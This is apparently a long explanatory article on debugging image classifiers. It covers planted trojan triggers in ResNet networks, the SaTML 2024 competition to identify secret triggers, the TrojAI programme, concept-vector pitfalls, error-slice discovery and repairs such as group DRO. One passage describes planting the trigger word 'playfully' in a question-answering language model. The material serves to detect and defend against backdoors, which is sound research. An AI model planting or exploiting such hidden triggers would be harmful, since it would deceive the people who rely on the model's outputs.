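SNAFUE found working patches for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks that its developers knew of. They then tried it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network, a ResNet-18, already tended to confuse. Adding a cat to a picture of an envelope can change the predicted class to "carton", and adding a young child to a bicycle built for two can change it to "tricycle". Of the 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% worked on at least half of the photographs, after subtracting the rate at which the network predicted the target class without a patch.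 In a control, 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the target class reached this level, so the natural patches were somewhat less effective, though they are much more informative to an engineer.

Unrelated classes were much harder. For 100 pairs of a clothing item and a traffic-related object, only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on at least half the photographs. The synthetic patches usually did, so the low success rate may reflect a limit of SNAFUE or of natural pictures in general.

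SNAFUE can also miss a trigger that is among its candidate pictures. When Casper and colleagues added the four actual patch triggers to the candidates, SNAFUE's final ten included the right one for only two of the four trojans. SNAFUE cannot find a trigger that is missing from the candidates.

### What a thousand people recognised

The 2023 benchmark compared nine tools: TABOR, adversarial patches, the two feature-level methods, SNAFUE and four kinds of feature visualisation (activation maximisation). Each tool made pictures for all 12 trojans. A separate group of 100 people for each tool saw ten pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine tools together, which brought the total to 1,000 participants.

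The best single tool scored 49% on average. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, a recognition rate of r gives a score of

r + (1 − r) / 8

and a score of 49% means that they recognised it about 42% of the time. The leading group consisted of SNAFUE, both feature-level methods and one kind of visualisation that maximises the target class's logit. TABOR was among the worst. Visualising individual units inside the network worked less well than visualising the output for the target class, probably because several units together represent a trigger and many of them also respond to other things.

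Showing people the pictures from all nine tools gave the highest score, but the lead wasn't statistically significant. A better reason to use several tools is that they often succeeded on different trojans. No tool worked reliably on style trojans, even though these triggers succeed between 82% and 100% of the time, so weak faults don't explain the failures. Most of these tools look for a localised object, whereas a style changes the texture of the whole image. A classifier that responds to dense foliage or fog might have a similar fault, which these tools could easily miss.

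Some scores above 12.5% may be coincidental. TABOR's pictures looked like noise, but participants still had to choose an option, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise sometimes looked most like the right one. The researchers could have checked this by making pictures from a network without trojans and asking the same questions about them.

A thousand participants is a large sample, but testing only 12 trojans leaves a tool's average score uncertain, and recruiting more people wouldn't reduce that uncertainty. Suppose a tool scores 90% on six trojans and 10% on the other six. Its average is 50%, but that could easily shift by 12 points (one standard error) with a different set of similar trojans.

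Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency methods, which had an easier task because they received images with the patch already in them. Using two older network designs, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the researchers measured how closely the area each method highlighted matched the patch's true position. The baseline was a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the baseline.

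### Guessing the secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of opening the benchmark to other researchers. One challenge was to beat a score of 49% on the 12 known trojans. RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the feature-level method that trains a generator, set a new record, but style trojans remained unsolved.

The other challenge was to name the four secret triggers by any means.

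| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

This is stronger evidence than the multiple-choice results, because nobody supplied the answer as an option. But there were only four triggers, all natural objects, and the experts had no time limit.

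Prototype Generation changes pixels with few restrictions. Maximising the logit brought out the class's ordinary features and hid the trojan, so its developers used a different objective. FEUD optimises a patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then turns the patch and description into a clearer picture with a diffusion model.

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) trains a linear layer that converts CLIP's encoding of a word into a direction in the classifier's activations. It then measures sensitivity as TCAV does, but ranks concepts by the size of the sensitivity. The method doesn't generate images or need example images, so users can quickly test thousands of words, including any they think of along the way.

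Both entries that named all four triggers describe comparing the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs can look for concepts that affect the trojaned network more than they affect an ordinary ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 compares which classes each network confuses. Comparing networks is a sensible way to find a trojan, but it can miss an accidental fault that both networks share, as can DiG-IN's comparison of two classifiers.

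Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a planted fault that is more like an accidental one. They took a set of chest X-rays and removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A ResNet-50 trained on the remaining images could use a device as a sign of a collapsed lung. They ranked 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by their influence on the model's "collapsed lung" output. Of the top 50, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a model trained on the full data.

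The biased model's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.68 on the ordinary test set but 0.81 on a test set with the same bias. A hospital whose test data shared that bias would therefore have seen the higher score and no sign of the fault. TextCAVs revealed the fault without using any test images. However, this was an extreme case, because every training patient with a collapsed lung had a device.

### How closely a trojan resembles a real fault

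Trojans may be easier to find than accidental faults because the network learns them strongly. The defence in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, meaning roughly that adding one more example of it changes the trained model the most. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, real debugging may be much harder than their benchmark.

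This concern applies most clearly to the patches, which work more than 90% of the time. The natural-object trojans work only 18% to 43% of the time. Plants and trees triggered "koala" in an ordinary ResNet-50 48% of the time, though on a test set that favours successful triggers. By this measure, a fork isn't an unusually strong trigger, so the competition's success with natural objects is encouraging.

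The benchmark also makes the search easier by giving the tools the wrong label to aim for and, where it matters, the class to start from. An engineer with an unfamiliar network would have to try all 1,000 labels, or 999,000 pairs of classes for faults that depend on a combination. SNAFUE's large search covered only 5,000 pairs, all of classes that the network already confused, so it is unlikely to have included wallets and orangutans.

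The answer key can also miss a tool's real findings, because it lists only what the researchers planted. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports that other triggers can work too. In each of eight trojaned classifiers, at least one of four alternative triggers succeeded 100% of the time. A tool that found one of these would have found a real weakness, but it would be scored as a failure on a multiple-choice question about the planted trigger. The same is true of a tool that reveals an accidental trigger for "bucket" instead of the planted apple.

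TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, ran a much larger set of tests in which teams only had to judge whether each network contained a trojan. According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), about half the networks in each round had trojans, with triggers such as pixel patterns and Instagram filters. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. TABOR takes this general approach, working backwards from the wrong label to a trigger.

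TABOR's poor result in the 2023 benchmark doesn't contradict this. To detect a trojan, a program only needs to find that some suspiciously effective trigger exists, even if the reconstruction looks like noise, but an engineer who wants to know that forks cause the problem needs a picture that a person can recognise.

Reese and colleagues call accidental associations, such as one between cows and grass, "natural trojans". "Clean" networks can contain them too, which makes those networks an imperfect comparison.

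In one of the programme's experiments on language models, researchers planted the trigger word "playfully" in a question-answering model. They then looked for signs of it using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. In several layers, texts with and without the trigger had fewer features in common in the poisoned model than in a clean one. But harmless texts, used as a control, showed the same difference, so the researchers couldn't conclude that they had found the trojan.

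The 2023 benchmark and the competition did not include DEXTER or RLPO, which both came out later, in 2025. DEXTER's developers tested it on a planted gender imbalance, but their raters knew the answer. The competition's four secret triggers were a stricter test because entrants had to name them without being told what they were.

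## False alarms and missed failures

A search for triggers can report a concept that has no effect on the classifier, or it can miss one that does. Guarding against the first error can make the second more likely.

### Pictures that lack the object

If a generator leaves out the object that the prompt names, the classifier may answer sensibly and the program will still record an error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier mislabels 0.5% of flies whether or not they sit on a flower. The generator leaves the fly out of 0.2% of plain pictures and 3% of pictures with a flower. The classifier never labels a picture "fly" when there isn't one, so all of these pictures count as errors. The measured error rates are then about 0.7% and 3.5%. The flower appears to make errors five times as common, although it has no effect on the classifier.

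*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) applies 14 changes, such as heavy snow or a cartoon style, to pictures of ImageNet classes at increasing strengths. A strong change can distort an object beyond recognition, so the paper tests two filters that remove such pictures automatically. The usual filter uses CLIP to check how well a picture matches the class name. The paper's own filter also checks the picture against a second phrase that includes the change, and compares it with its unchanged version in two ways. It discards a picture that fails two of the four checks.

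| Filter | Pictures without the class that it removes | Valid pictures that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and class name | 90% | 36% |
| Four checks | 88% | 12% |

The valid pictures that CLIP removes tend to be difficult ones, so a ResNet-50 looked more robust on the CLIP-filtered set than on a set that people had filtered. An overly strict filter can therefore hide real failures. In a user study, about 1% of the pictures that passed the better filter still didn't show the class. That 1% matters little when accuracy falls by many points, but it matters a great deal for rare errors such as the "bee" label for flies on flowers, which Wiles and colleagues measured at 0.72%. Counting only one wrong label, as they did, gives some protection, because a picture of a flower with no fly adds to the count only if the classifier labels it "bee".

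### Traces of the generator

A generated image can show the right object and still differ from a photograph in ways that affect the classifier. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) lists distorted textures and structure, errors in fine detail, and a lack of variety as possible reasons why generated images make poor training data. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 rely heavily on texture, so faults that a person overlooks may affect their output.

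In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) measured the effect with three generators from late 2025. They made 60,000 pictures of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, an older collection of tiny photographs. With no trigger added, a ResNet-50 trained on the real photographs scored 93.7% on real test images and 84.7% on the generated ones. Swin-Base's accuracy fell by only about two points. One prompt in five asked for something difficult, such as a partly hidden object, which probably explains some of the drop.

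Generated pictures can also be too easy for the classifier, as Imagen's flies were. An error rate on pictures with a suspected trigger therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate on pictures from the same generator that lack the trigger. Even that comparison fails if adding the trigger changes how well the generator draws everything else.

Khan and colleagues also trained 17 networks to tell real photographs from generated ones. They were right 97% to 99.9% of the time for generators they had trained on, but only 79% to 96% for a generator they hadn't seen. So networks can detect traces of a generator, and those traces partly differ from one generator to another. An error that depends on such a trace may disappear when someone repeats the test with a second generator. The pictures in this study were only 32 pixels wide, so the figures may not apply to full-sized images.

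### Concept vectors that encode the surroundings

Concept activation vectors can mislead even when every picture is a real photograph. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested whether the vectors represent the concepts they are named after. The researchers used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. For each kind, they trained the usual linear classifier, or probe, on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it.

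They then ran each probe on more photographs without the object, collected 50 in which it wrongly detected the object, and used these as the positive examples for a second probe. The positive examples for the second "horse" probe were therefore all pictures that, according to the labels, contained no horse.

On new photographs, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Much of what a probe uses to detect a horse therefore seems to be present in pictures without horses. If the dataset's labels missed a few horses, the second probe's score would be somewhat too high.

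In another experiment, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random scenes. They also measured how much of each probe's positive evidence came from inside the object's outline.

| Probe | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, random background | Evidence from inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual probe | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Usual probe, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
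| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Trained on outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

With random backgrounds, the usual probe does little better than guessing. The altered photographs look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop, but the probe trained on outlines loses only about four points on the same photographs. The last column is harder to interpret because some objects fill only a small part of the picture.

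A TCAV score for "car" may therefore partly measure the effect of roads. *Explaining Explainability* calls this mixing of related concepts entanglement. Kim and colleagues recommend repeated tests against random photographs, but these don't catch the problem, because a vector that reliably encodes roads will pass every time.

The vectors do carry some information about their concepts. Moving activations towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. But a high score alone doesn't show which part of the vector is responsible.

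One can look for the cause by mapping where in a photograph the vector responds. For "building", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that it often responded to the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. They also tried removing the part that the ordinary vector v shares with the vector u from the second probe:

corrected v = v − (v · u)u

where both vectors have length 1. For "car", activation maximisation then produced pictures with far less road and vegetation. This is a promising example, but they didn't measure whether the correction makes TCAV scores more accurate.

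### Generated concepts compared with real ones

RLPO trains its concept vectors on generated pictures, which may not give the same results as real photographs. Astolfi and colleagues compared the two for 41 concepts, including textures such as "striped" and objects such as "guitarist". They used 3,860 real photographs, along with 200 generated pictures per concept from each of three generators. They tested four ImageNet classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception V3 and ConvNeXt.

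They measured importance with Visual-TCAV, a TCAV variant that accounts for the size of a concept's effect. They then had GPT-Image-1 remove the concept from photographs of the class and measured how much the concept's importance fell.

| Average over the concepts | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the vector from real photographs | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 | – |
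| Similarity among pictures of one concept (CLIP) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Absolute difference in importance from real photographs | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 | – |
| Fall in importance after removing the concept | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.031 |

The similarity between real and generated vectors varied widely between concepts. It was 0.70 to 0.82 for "guitarist", but only 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron".

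Switching from real to generated examples changed the concept's importance by about 0.04 on average. Removing the concept from the photographs changed it by only 0.031 on average when the vector came from real photographs. The choice of examples can therefore matter about as much as whether the concept is present. This comparison is rough, because the first figure averages absolute differences and the second lets rises and falls cancel out.

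The disagreement between generated and real pictures shows that a score from generated pictures needs checking against real ones. Generating more pictures is no substitute, because it makes the vector more stable without necessarily adding the missing variety. However, these results don't establish that the real photographs give the correct vector. Each concept had only 50 to 120 of them, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how easily a vector picks up an object's surroundings. The prompts for textures specified that the texture should fill the frame, which might even remove some misleading background from the generated pictures.

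### Fifty false alarms from a thousand tests

Even a sound test produces false alarms if someone runs it often enough. If an engineer tests 1,000 concepts at the 5% significance level and none of them affects the classifier, about 50 will still pass by chance.

If ten of the 1,000 are real triggers and the test detects 80% of them, the engineer will report about eight real triggers and 50 false ones, so only 14% of the reports will be correct. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005%, keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes weak triggers much harder to detect.

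A less drastic remedy is to repeat the test on the 58 reported concepts with new images. About six real triggers and two or three false ones will pass. An engineer who relies on a single round of testing must count every candidate the search scored, including those it discarded.

Repeating the test protects only against chance errors. If a generator tends to leave out the fly when it draws a flower, it will do the same in the next thousand pictures, and the false alarm will pass again.

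### An order for the checks

Real photographs are the best place to start, because generated images can lack the requested object or carry traces of the generator. Wiles and colleagues used real photographs to check their findings about flies and crayfish. To check a suspected false report, the engineer needs photographs that show the feature without the object. Checking a suspected miss takes photographs of the object with and without the feature. Whoever chooses the photographs shouldn't know how the classifier labels them, or they may favour pictures that fool it.

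A fly on a flower may also be smaller in the frame than a fly on a wall, so the next step is an edit that adds or removes only the suspected trigger. Dünkel and colleagues do this with small additions to the generator's weights that act as a slider for snow or fog. They leave the slider off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout takes shape, so that the layout stays roughly the same. They then turn the slider up to find the strength at which the classifier first gives a wrong label. They caution that the generator's own associations can still introduce other changes along with the snow.

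Editing a concept out of an image works better for surroundings than for properties of the object itself. Astolfi and colleagues had GPT-Image-1 remove the grass from a photograph of a golf ball, which left the ball intact. They also tried removing the ball's roundness, which changes the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Across their tests, a larger fall in a concept's importance tended to go with a larger fall in the class probability (rank correlation 0.66), which suggests that the edits often removed something relevant. An unrelated edit of about the same size would help show whether editing alone changes the label.

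A second generator matters more when suitable photographs are scarce. It should differ from the first in design and, if possible, in training data. If images from both trigger the error, a quirk of one generator is less likely to be the cause, though the two may still share a fault.

Findings that rest on concept vectors also need random controls. The engineer runs the whole procedure on sets of unrelated pictures and counts how many pass. If 10% of these meaningless concepts pass, passing isn't strong evidence. Schnoor and colleagues trace the randomness in a TCAV score to the class images, the concept images and the comparison images, so the controls should vary all three. A stricter control uses pictures of the concept's usual surroundings without the concept. If pictures of empty roads score as high as pictures of cars, the finding is probably about roads.

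### Why a search can miss a real trigger

The starting words exclude many triggers. RLPO's list of 20, for example, leaves out features that few of the class's photographs show. RLPO also draws pictures for one word at a time, so when a trigger needs two features together, RLPO will find it only if the generator happens to draw both.

DEXTER has no such list, but it can't use words outside its vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary alone allows more than 900 million combinations for two blanks. A search of 5,000 steps can try only a tiny fraction of them, so it relies on gradients to find useful words.

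The search can also miss a trigger because of its objective. Suppose a feeder raises the "hummingbird" logit by 4 and a hummingbird raises it by 9. A search that maximises the logit may end with a picture of the bird and never reveal that the feeder matters. To find the feeder, the search would have to penalise pictures that contain the bird. Maximising a score also won't reveal what makes the classifier miss an object. For the cow on the beach, the search would have to lower the "cow" score while keeping the cow clearly visible.

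### What image generators leave out

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared real images with the output of four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) to see which concepts the generators leave out. All four are old now, but DEXTER and RLPO also used early versions of Stable Diffusion.

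The researchers took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B and had each generator draw a picture from every caption. They passed the real and generated images through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and split its activations into 32,000 simpler features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For every concept, they calculated

δ = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images)

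where σ is the logistic function. If the averages are equal, δ is 0.5. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which requires a difference of about −2.2, and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

The suppressed concepts included DVD discs, white space on documents and bird feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues found that bird feeders trigger "hummingbird", so a search that relies on one of these generators could easily miss that trigger. The exaggerated concepts included palm trees and wooden backgrounds, which a search might find too often.

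δ can be low even for something a generator can draw, because captions often omit things that are in the photograph. A generator might draw the feeder if the prompt named it. In one example, however, the caption specified white space on a document, and none of the four generators produced it.

After a search with one version of Stable Diffusion, switching to PixArt or Kandinsky should reveal more that is new than switching to the other version. Across all concepts, the δ values of the two Stable Diffusion versions had a correlation of 0.82, while their correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky were much lower, at 0.41 and 0.46. Some gaps are specific to one model, such as Kandinsky's failure to draw a pan. Others appear in all four models, so no second generator from this group would fill them.

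Concepts that are rare in real images tended to show the largest mismatches. This is a problem for medical and industrial work, where the important features are often rare on the web. A general-purpose generator may draw an unusual chest tube or a hairline crack in a weld incorrectly. This is an inference, because Bohacek and colleagues tested only web images. Their method can also miss any concept that DINOv2 represents poorly, which may well include signs that only a radiologist would notice.

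A classifier for X-rays or factory parts therefore needs more real images, checked by experts in the field. A manufacturer can sometimes make the comparison directly, for instance by photographing the same part with and without a reflection. A hospital has much less freedom to do this with patients, so it depends more on existing images.

### Looking for errors in real data

Error-slice discovery runs the classifier on a labelled dataset, groups similar images, and looks for groups with unusually many errors. It does not use a generator.

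Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Benchmarks* on photographs of dog breeds and military vehicles. Their method encodes each image with a CLIP model and subtracts the average encoding of its class, which shifts the emphasis from the dog to its surroundings. It then groups the results, and GPT-5 mini describes each group.

The dog classifier was 90% accurate on 887 test images. The method formed nine groups, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture, but left 53% of the images ungrouped. Accuracy was lowest in a group of 14 blurred or low-resolution pictures with cluttered backgrounds, where the classifier made four errors (71% accuracy). A classifier with a uniform 10% error rate would make at least four errors in 14 images about 4% of the time. If each of the nine groups had that same chance of doing this badly by luck, at least one would do so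 about a third of the time. The apparent weakness on blurred, cluttered pictures is worth following up, but it isn't yet established.

The method did better when the researchers added snow, rain, blur or black bars to every image. All the images then fell into three groups, largely by kind of damage, although snow and rain ended up together. An ordinary test set would rarely contain such a clear signal.

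The 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos in Ukraine were grouped mostly by video. One group came almost entirely from a single low-quality video, and the classifier labelled only 44% of that group's pictures correctly. The automatic description mentioned silhouettes, colour and lighting but not the poor quality. When Alblas and colleagues combined several military datasets, most of the 22 groups came from just one of them. Someone could have found much of this from the file records.

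Medical images often come with written reports and other records that can help with the grouping. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested this in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, using chest X-rays with three planted faults. In the first, support devices appeared mostly in training images without a collapsed lung, so a classifier could learn to treat a device as evidence that the lung had not collapsed. In the second, the training data included very few side views of enlarged hearts. In the third, 30% of the front-view images with an abnormality had the wrong label.

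For each fault, the researchers repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 images and searched for the fault among 300 test images, 60 of which belonged to the affected group. The table shows precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the affected group.

| Information used for grouping | Devices | Rare side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
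| Image and records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and records | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Records only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, without grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The records include the direction of the view, which explains their success with side views. Wrong labels were the hardest fault, and half of the combinations the researchers tried did no better than listing all the errors. Results improved when the affected group made up 30% of the test images instead of 20%, so the small test set was part of the problem.

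These scores are also somewhat optimistic. In every run, Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five slices. An auditor who didn't know the planted fault couldn't have told which slice was best. Ten correct images would get a perfect score even if the method missed the other 50. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers mostly avoid measuring how much a method misses, because the result depends on how they match its slices to the true ones.

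Slice discovery can reveal failures that no one would have thought to put in a prompt, such as those caused by a hospital's wrong labels or a particular camera's poor footage. It also shows how common the affected images are, at least in that dataset. But it can't find an error on an empty bird feeder if every feeder in the data has a hummingbird beside it. A generator can draw the empty feeder, or put a baseball beside a whale, and then produce hundreds more pictures to measure the effect. The two approaches are most useful together, because a slice can suggest causes, such as blur or clutter, and edited images can then test each one separately.

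### What an empty result means

Suppose an engineer tests 300 pictures of a suspected failure and finds no errors. The true error rate p could still be about 1%, since a rate that high would leave 300 pictures free of errors 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a classifier makes no errors on n pictures, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Even the known link between flowers and "bee" would produce no errors in 300 pictures about 11% of the time, assuming the error rate seen in Imagen's pictures.

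The bound covers only pictures like the ones tested. There is no comparable bound for features that the search never tried, because nobody knows how many there are. Planted faults show roughly how often a tool finds faults of the same kind. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a classifier has a certain type of trigger, and that a tool finds half of such triggers and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the trigger exists falls only to 33%. The tools in the 2023 benchmark rarely identified changes of texture across a whole image, so an empty result would hardly change the estimate for that type of trigger.

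### Strong triggers and harmful ones

Most searches rank triggers by how strongly they affect the classifier, but the number of errors a trigger causes in use also depends on how often it occurs. The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Trigger A | Trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that contain it | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |
| Extra errors when it is present | 90% | 2% |
| Extra errors per million images | 0.09 | 4,000 |

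A search would probably report trigger A first and might miss trigger B. Generated images can't correct this ranking, because generators can overrepresent rare things, as Imagen did with blue crayfish. Estimates of how often each trigger occurs have to come from images taken where the classifier will be used.

Some strong effects are hardly errors. Dünkel and colleagues saw classifiers fail abruptly as pictures became more cartoon-like, and suggest the classifiers may have switched to "comic book", an ImageNet class. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but it is a fairly reasonable answer for a drawing of a dog. Other errors, such as labelling a person "ape", are serious even if they are rare. How often trigger A occurs naturally also matters less if an attacker can introduce it deliberately.

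## Repairing the model

If the checks confirm that hummingbird feeders trigger the label "hummingbird", engineers can add or remove training images, change how much each image counts during training, edit the trained network, or avoid using it on images that contain feeders. They then have to test whether the repair works on images they did not use to make it.

### Training images that break the link

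The simplest repair is to remove the photographs from which the network learned the association. About 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show a feeder and another 15% show part of one, so this could remove nearly a third of the class. Neuhaus and colleagues considered removing or down-weighting such images but judged that labelling them for all the affected classes was infeasible. Sorting each class's images by α, the direction's contribution to the logit, would speed up the labelling, but someone would still have to look at many pictures. The network would also still have no pictures of feeders under any other label, so nothing in its training data would show that a feeder isn't evidence of a bird.

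Training on counterexamples lowers the feeder's weight for the class "hummingbird". The higher the probability the network gives "hummingbird" for a photograph with another label, the more that photograph lowers the weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of an empty feeder has a feeder activation of 4 and the step size is 0.1. If the network gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.6, the photograph lowers the feeder's weight by 0.24. If the probability is only 0.05, it lowers the weight by 0.02. Pictures that wrongly get a high probability for "hummingbird" therefore correct the classifier fastest, and a search for triggers produces such pictures.

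None of the 1,000 ImageNet classes fits an empty bird feeder. Engineers could add a "bird feeder" or "none of these" class, which changes the list of possible answers. They could instead use photographs of bees on feeders, labelled "bee", but training on these also raises the feeder's weight for "bee".

Generated counterexamples can also teach the network to recognize traces of the generator instead of the bird, if all the empty feeders are generated and all the hummingbirds come from photographs. Generating images of hummingbirds at feeders as well would remove this cue.

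Taparia and colleagues tried to repair GoogLeNet, the 2014 classifier, with generated images. RLPO had found three important concepts for "tiger". Two of them, "orange black and white" and "orange and black", matched the animal, and both had a TCAV score of 0.66. The third, "blurry image", matched the background and scored 0.62. The researchers used a separate generator to make 100 tiger pictures based on the two animal concepts, then fine-tuned GoogLeNet on them. When they ran RLPO again, both animal concepts scored 1.0, and RLPO found a new concept, "whiskers".

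They conclude that the classifier now looks only at the tiger. The scores don't establish this. TCAV scores each concept separately, so a rise for stripes doesn't imply a fall for the background, and the paper gives no new score for "blurry image". It describes the accuracy after fine-tuning, 65.6%, as similar to before, but its text doesn't state the earlier figure. The method of repair also gives reason for doubt. Training on blurred backgrounds under other labels would directly lower the background's weight for "tiger", but all 100 pictures show tigers. A better test would have been to count how many blurred backgrounds without tigers the classifier labels "tiger" before and after fine-tuning.

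### Training for the worst group

Even when the training set contains counterexamples, there may be too few to matter. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a rare group contributes very little. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) set out this approach in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*. Write θ for the network's weights and ℓ for the loss on one image. The objective is

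θ* = the weights θ that minimise the maximum, over all groups g, of (the average of ℓ over the training images in g)

Each group usually combines a class with the presence or absence of a suspected cue. The table compares two invented classifiers for hummingbirds and bees.

| Group | Share of images | Loss, classifier A | Loss, classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, feeder | 14% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
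| Hummingbird, no feeder | 35% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bee, feeder | 1% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Bee, no feeder | 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average over all images | | **0.27** | **0.37** |
| Worst group | | **2.0** | **0.6** |

Ordinary training selects A, while group DRO selects B. The program keeps a weight for each group and increases it while the group's loss is high, so the bees on feeders eventually account for far more than 1% of the total weight in training.

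Group DRO can't help with a group that has no training images, so engineers would first have to add images of bees on feeders, which ImageNet's training set lacks. The method also requires a group label for each image, and the words from a trigger search can help assign these labels.

### From trigger words to groups

Carnemolla and colleagues tested this with DEXTER on two standard datasets with known faults. The CelebA task is to recognise blonde hair, and few of the blonde people are men. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear against their usual background.

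DEXTER ran four times per class with a single blank, each time excluding the words from earlier runs. For landbirds it found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for waterbirds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". CLIP then encoded every training image and compared it with the average encoding of each set of words. A landbird whose picture was closer to "lake" and "harbor" than to "woods" and "fence" went into the group of landbirds on water. For blonde hair, DEXTER found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

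The grouping makes mistakes. In one check, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.99 for one class but 0.76 for the other. Taking the most frequent words from a single run instead lowered the 0.76 to 0.66 or 0.67.

The researchers then trained a new classifier with group DRO. The table compares it with ordinary training and three other repairs. B2T takes its words from captions of misclassified images, and LADDER has a language model propose explanations for low-confidence predictions.

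| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| Group DRO, B2T's groups | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| LADDER | 89.2% | 89.8% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Group DRO, DEXTER's groups | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

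Worst-group accuracy on CelebA nearly doubles, from 47.7% to 91.3%. The apparent advantage of DEXTER's groups over the true ones is probably chance, because the result with true groups has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It is safer to conclude that four words per class can replace hand-made group labels in these two datasets.

Average accuracy on CelebA falls by 3.2 points, and accuracy outside the worst group falls by slightly more. If the worst group made up 1% of the images, its improvement would add about 0.4 points to the average, so accuracy on the other 99% would have to fall by about 3.7 points. This trade-off may well be worthwhile for a system that must treat men and women alike, but it might make a photo-sorting program worse.

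Repairing the model requires the dataset. CLIP has to sort the images, using their class labels, before group DRO can train on them. The paper's comparison lists DEXTER as the only method that works without data, but this is true only of its search for words. An outside auditor with only the model could report that "woman" triggers "blonde", but couldn't carry out this repair.

Tuning a repair's settings can also use information that engineers wouldn't normally have. The link between bird and background doesn't hold in Waterbirds' official validation images, so tuning on them favours settings that ignore the background. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by drawing its validation images from the biased training set.

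### When the groups miss the cause

CB-SLICE looks for error slices in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts and then choose a class from those predictions alone. Changing one concept's value and recalculating the class shows how much that concept contributed to an error. In one slice of Waterbirds, the model labelled landbirds "waterbird" after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The model correctly labelled about 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone doesn't explain the failures. Engineers who divided the images only by background would not correct the mistake about size.

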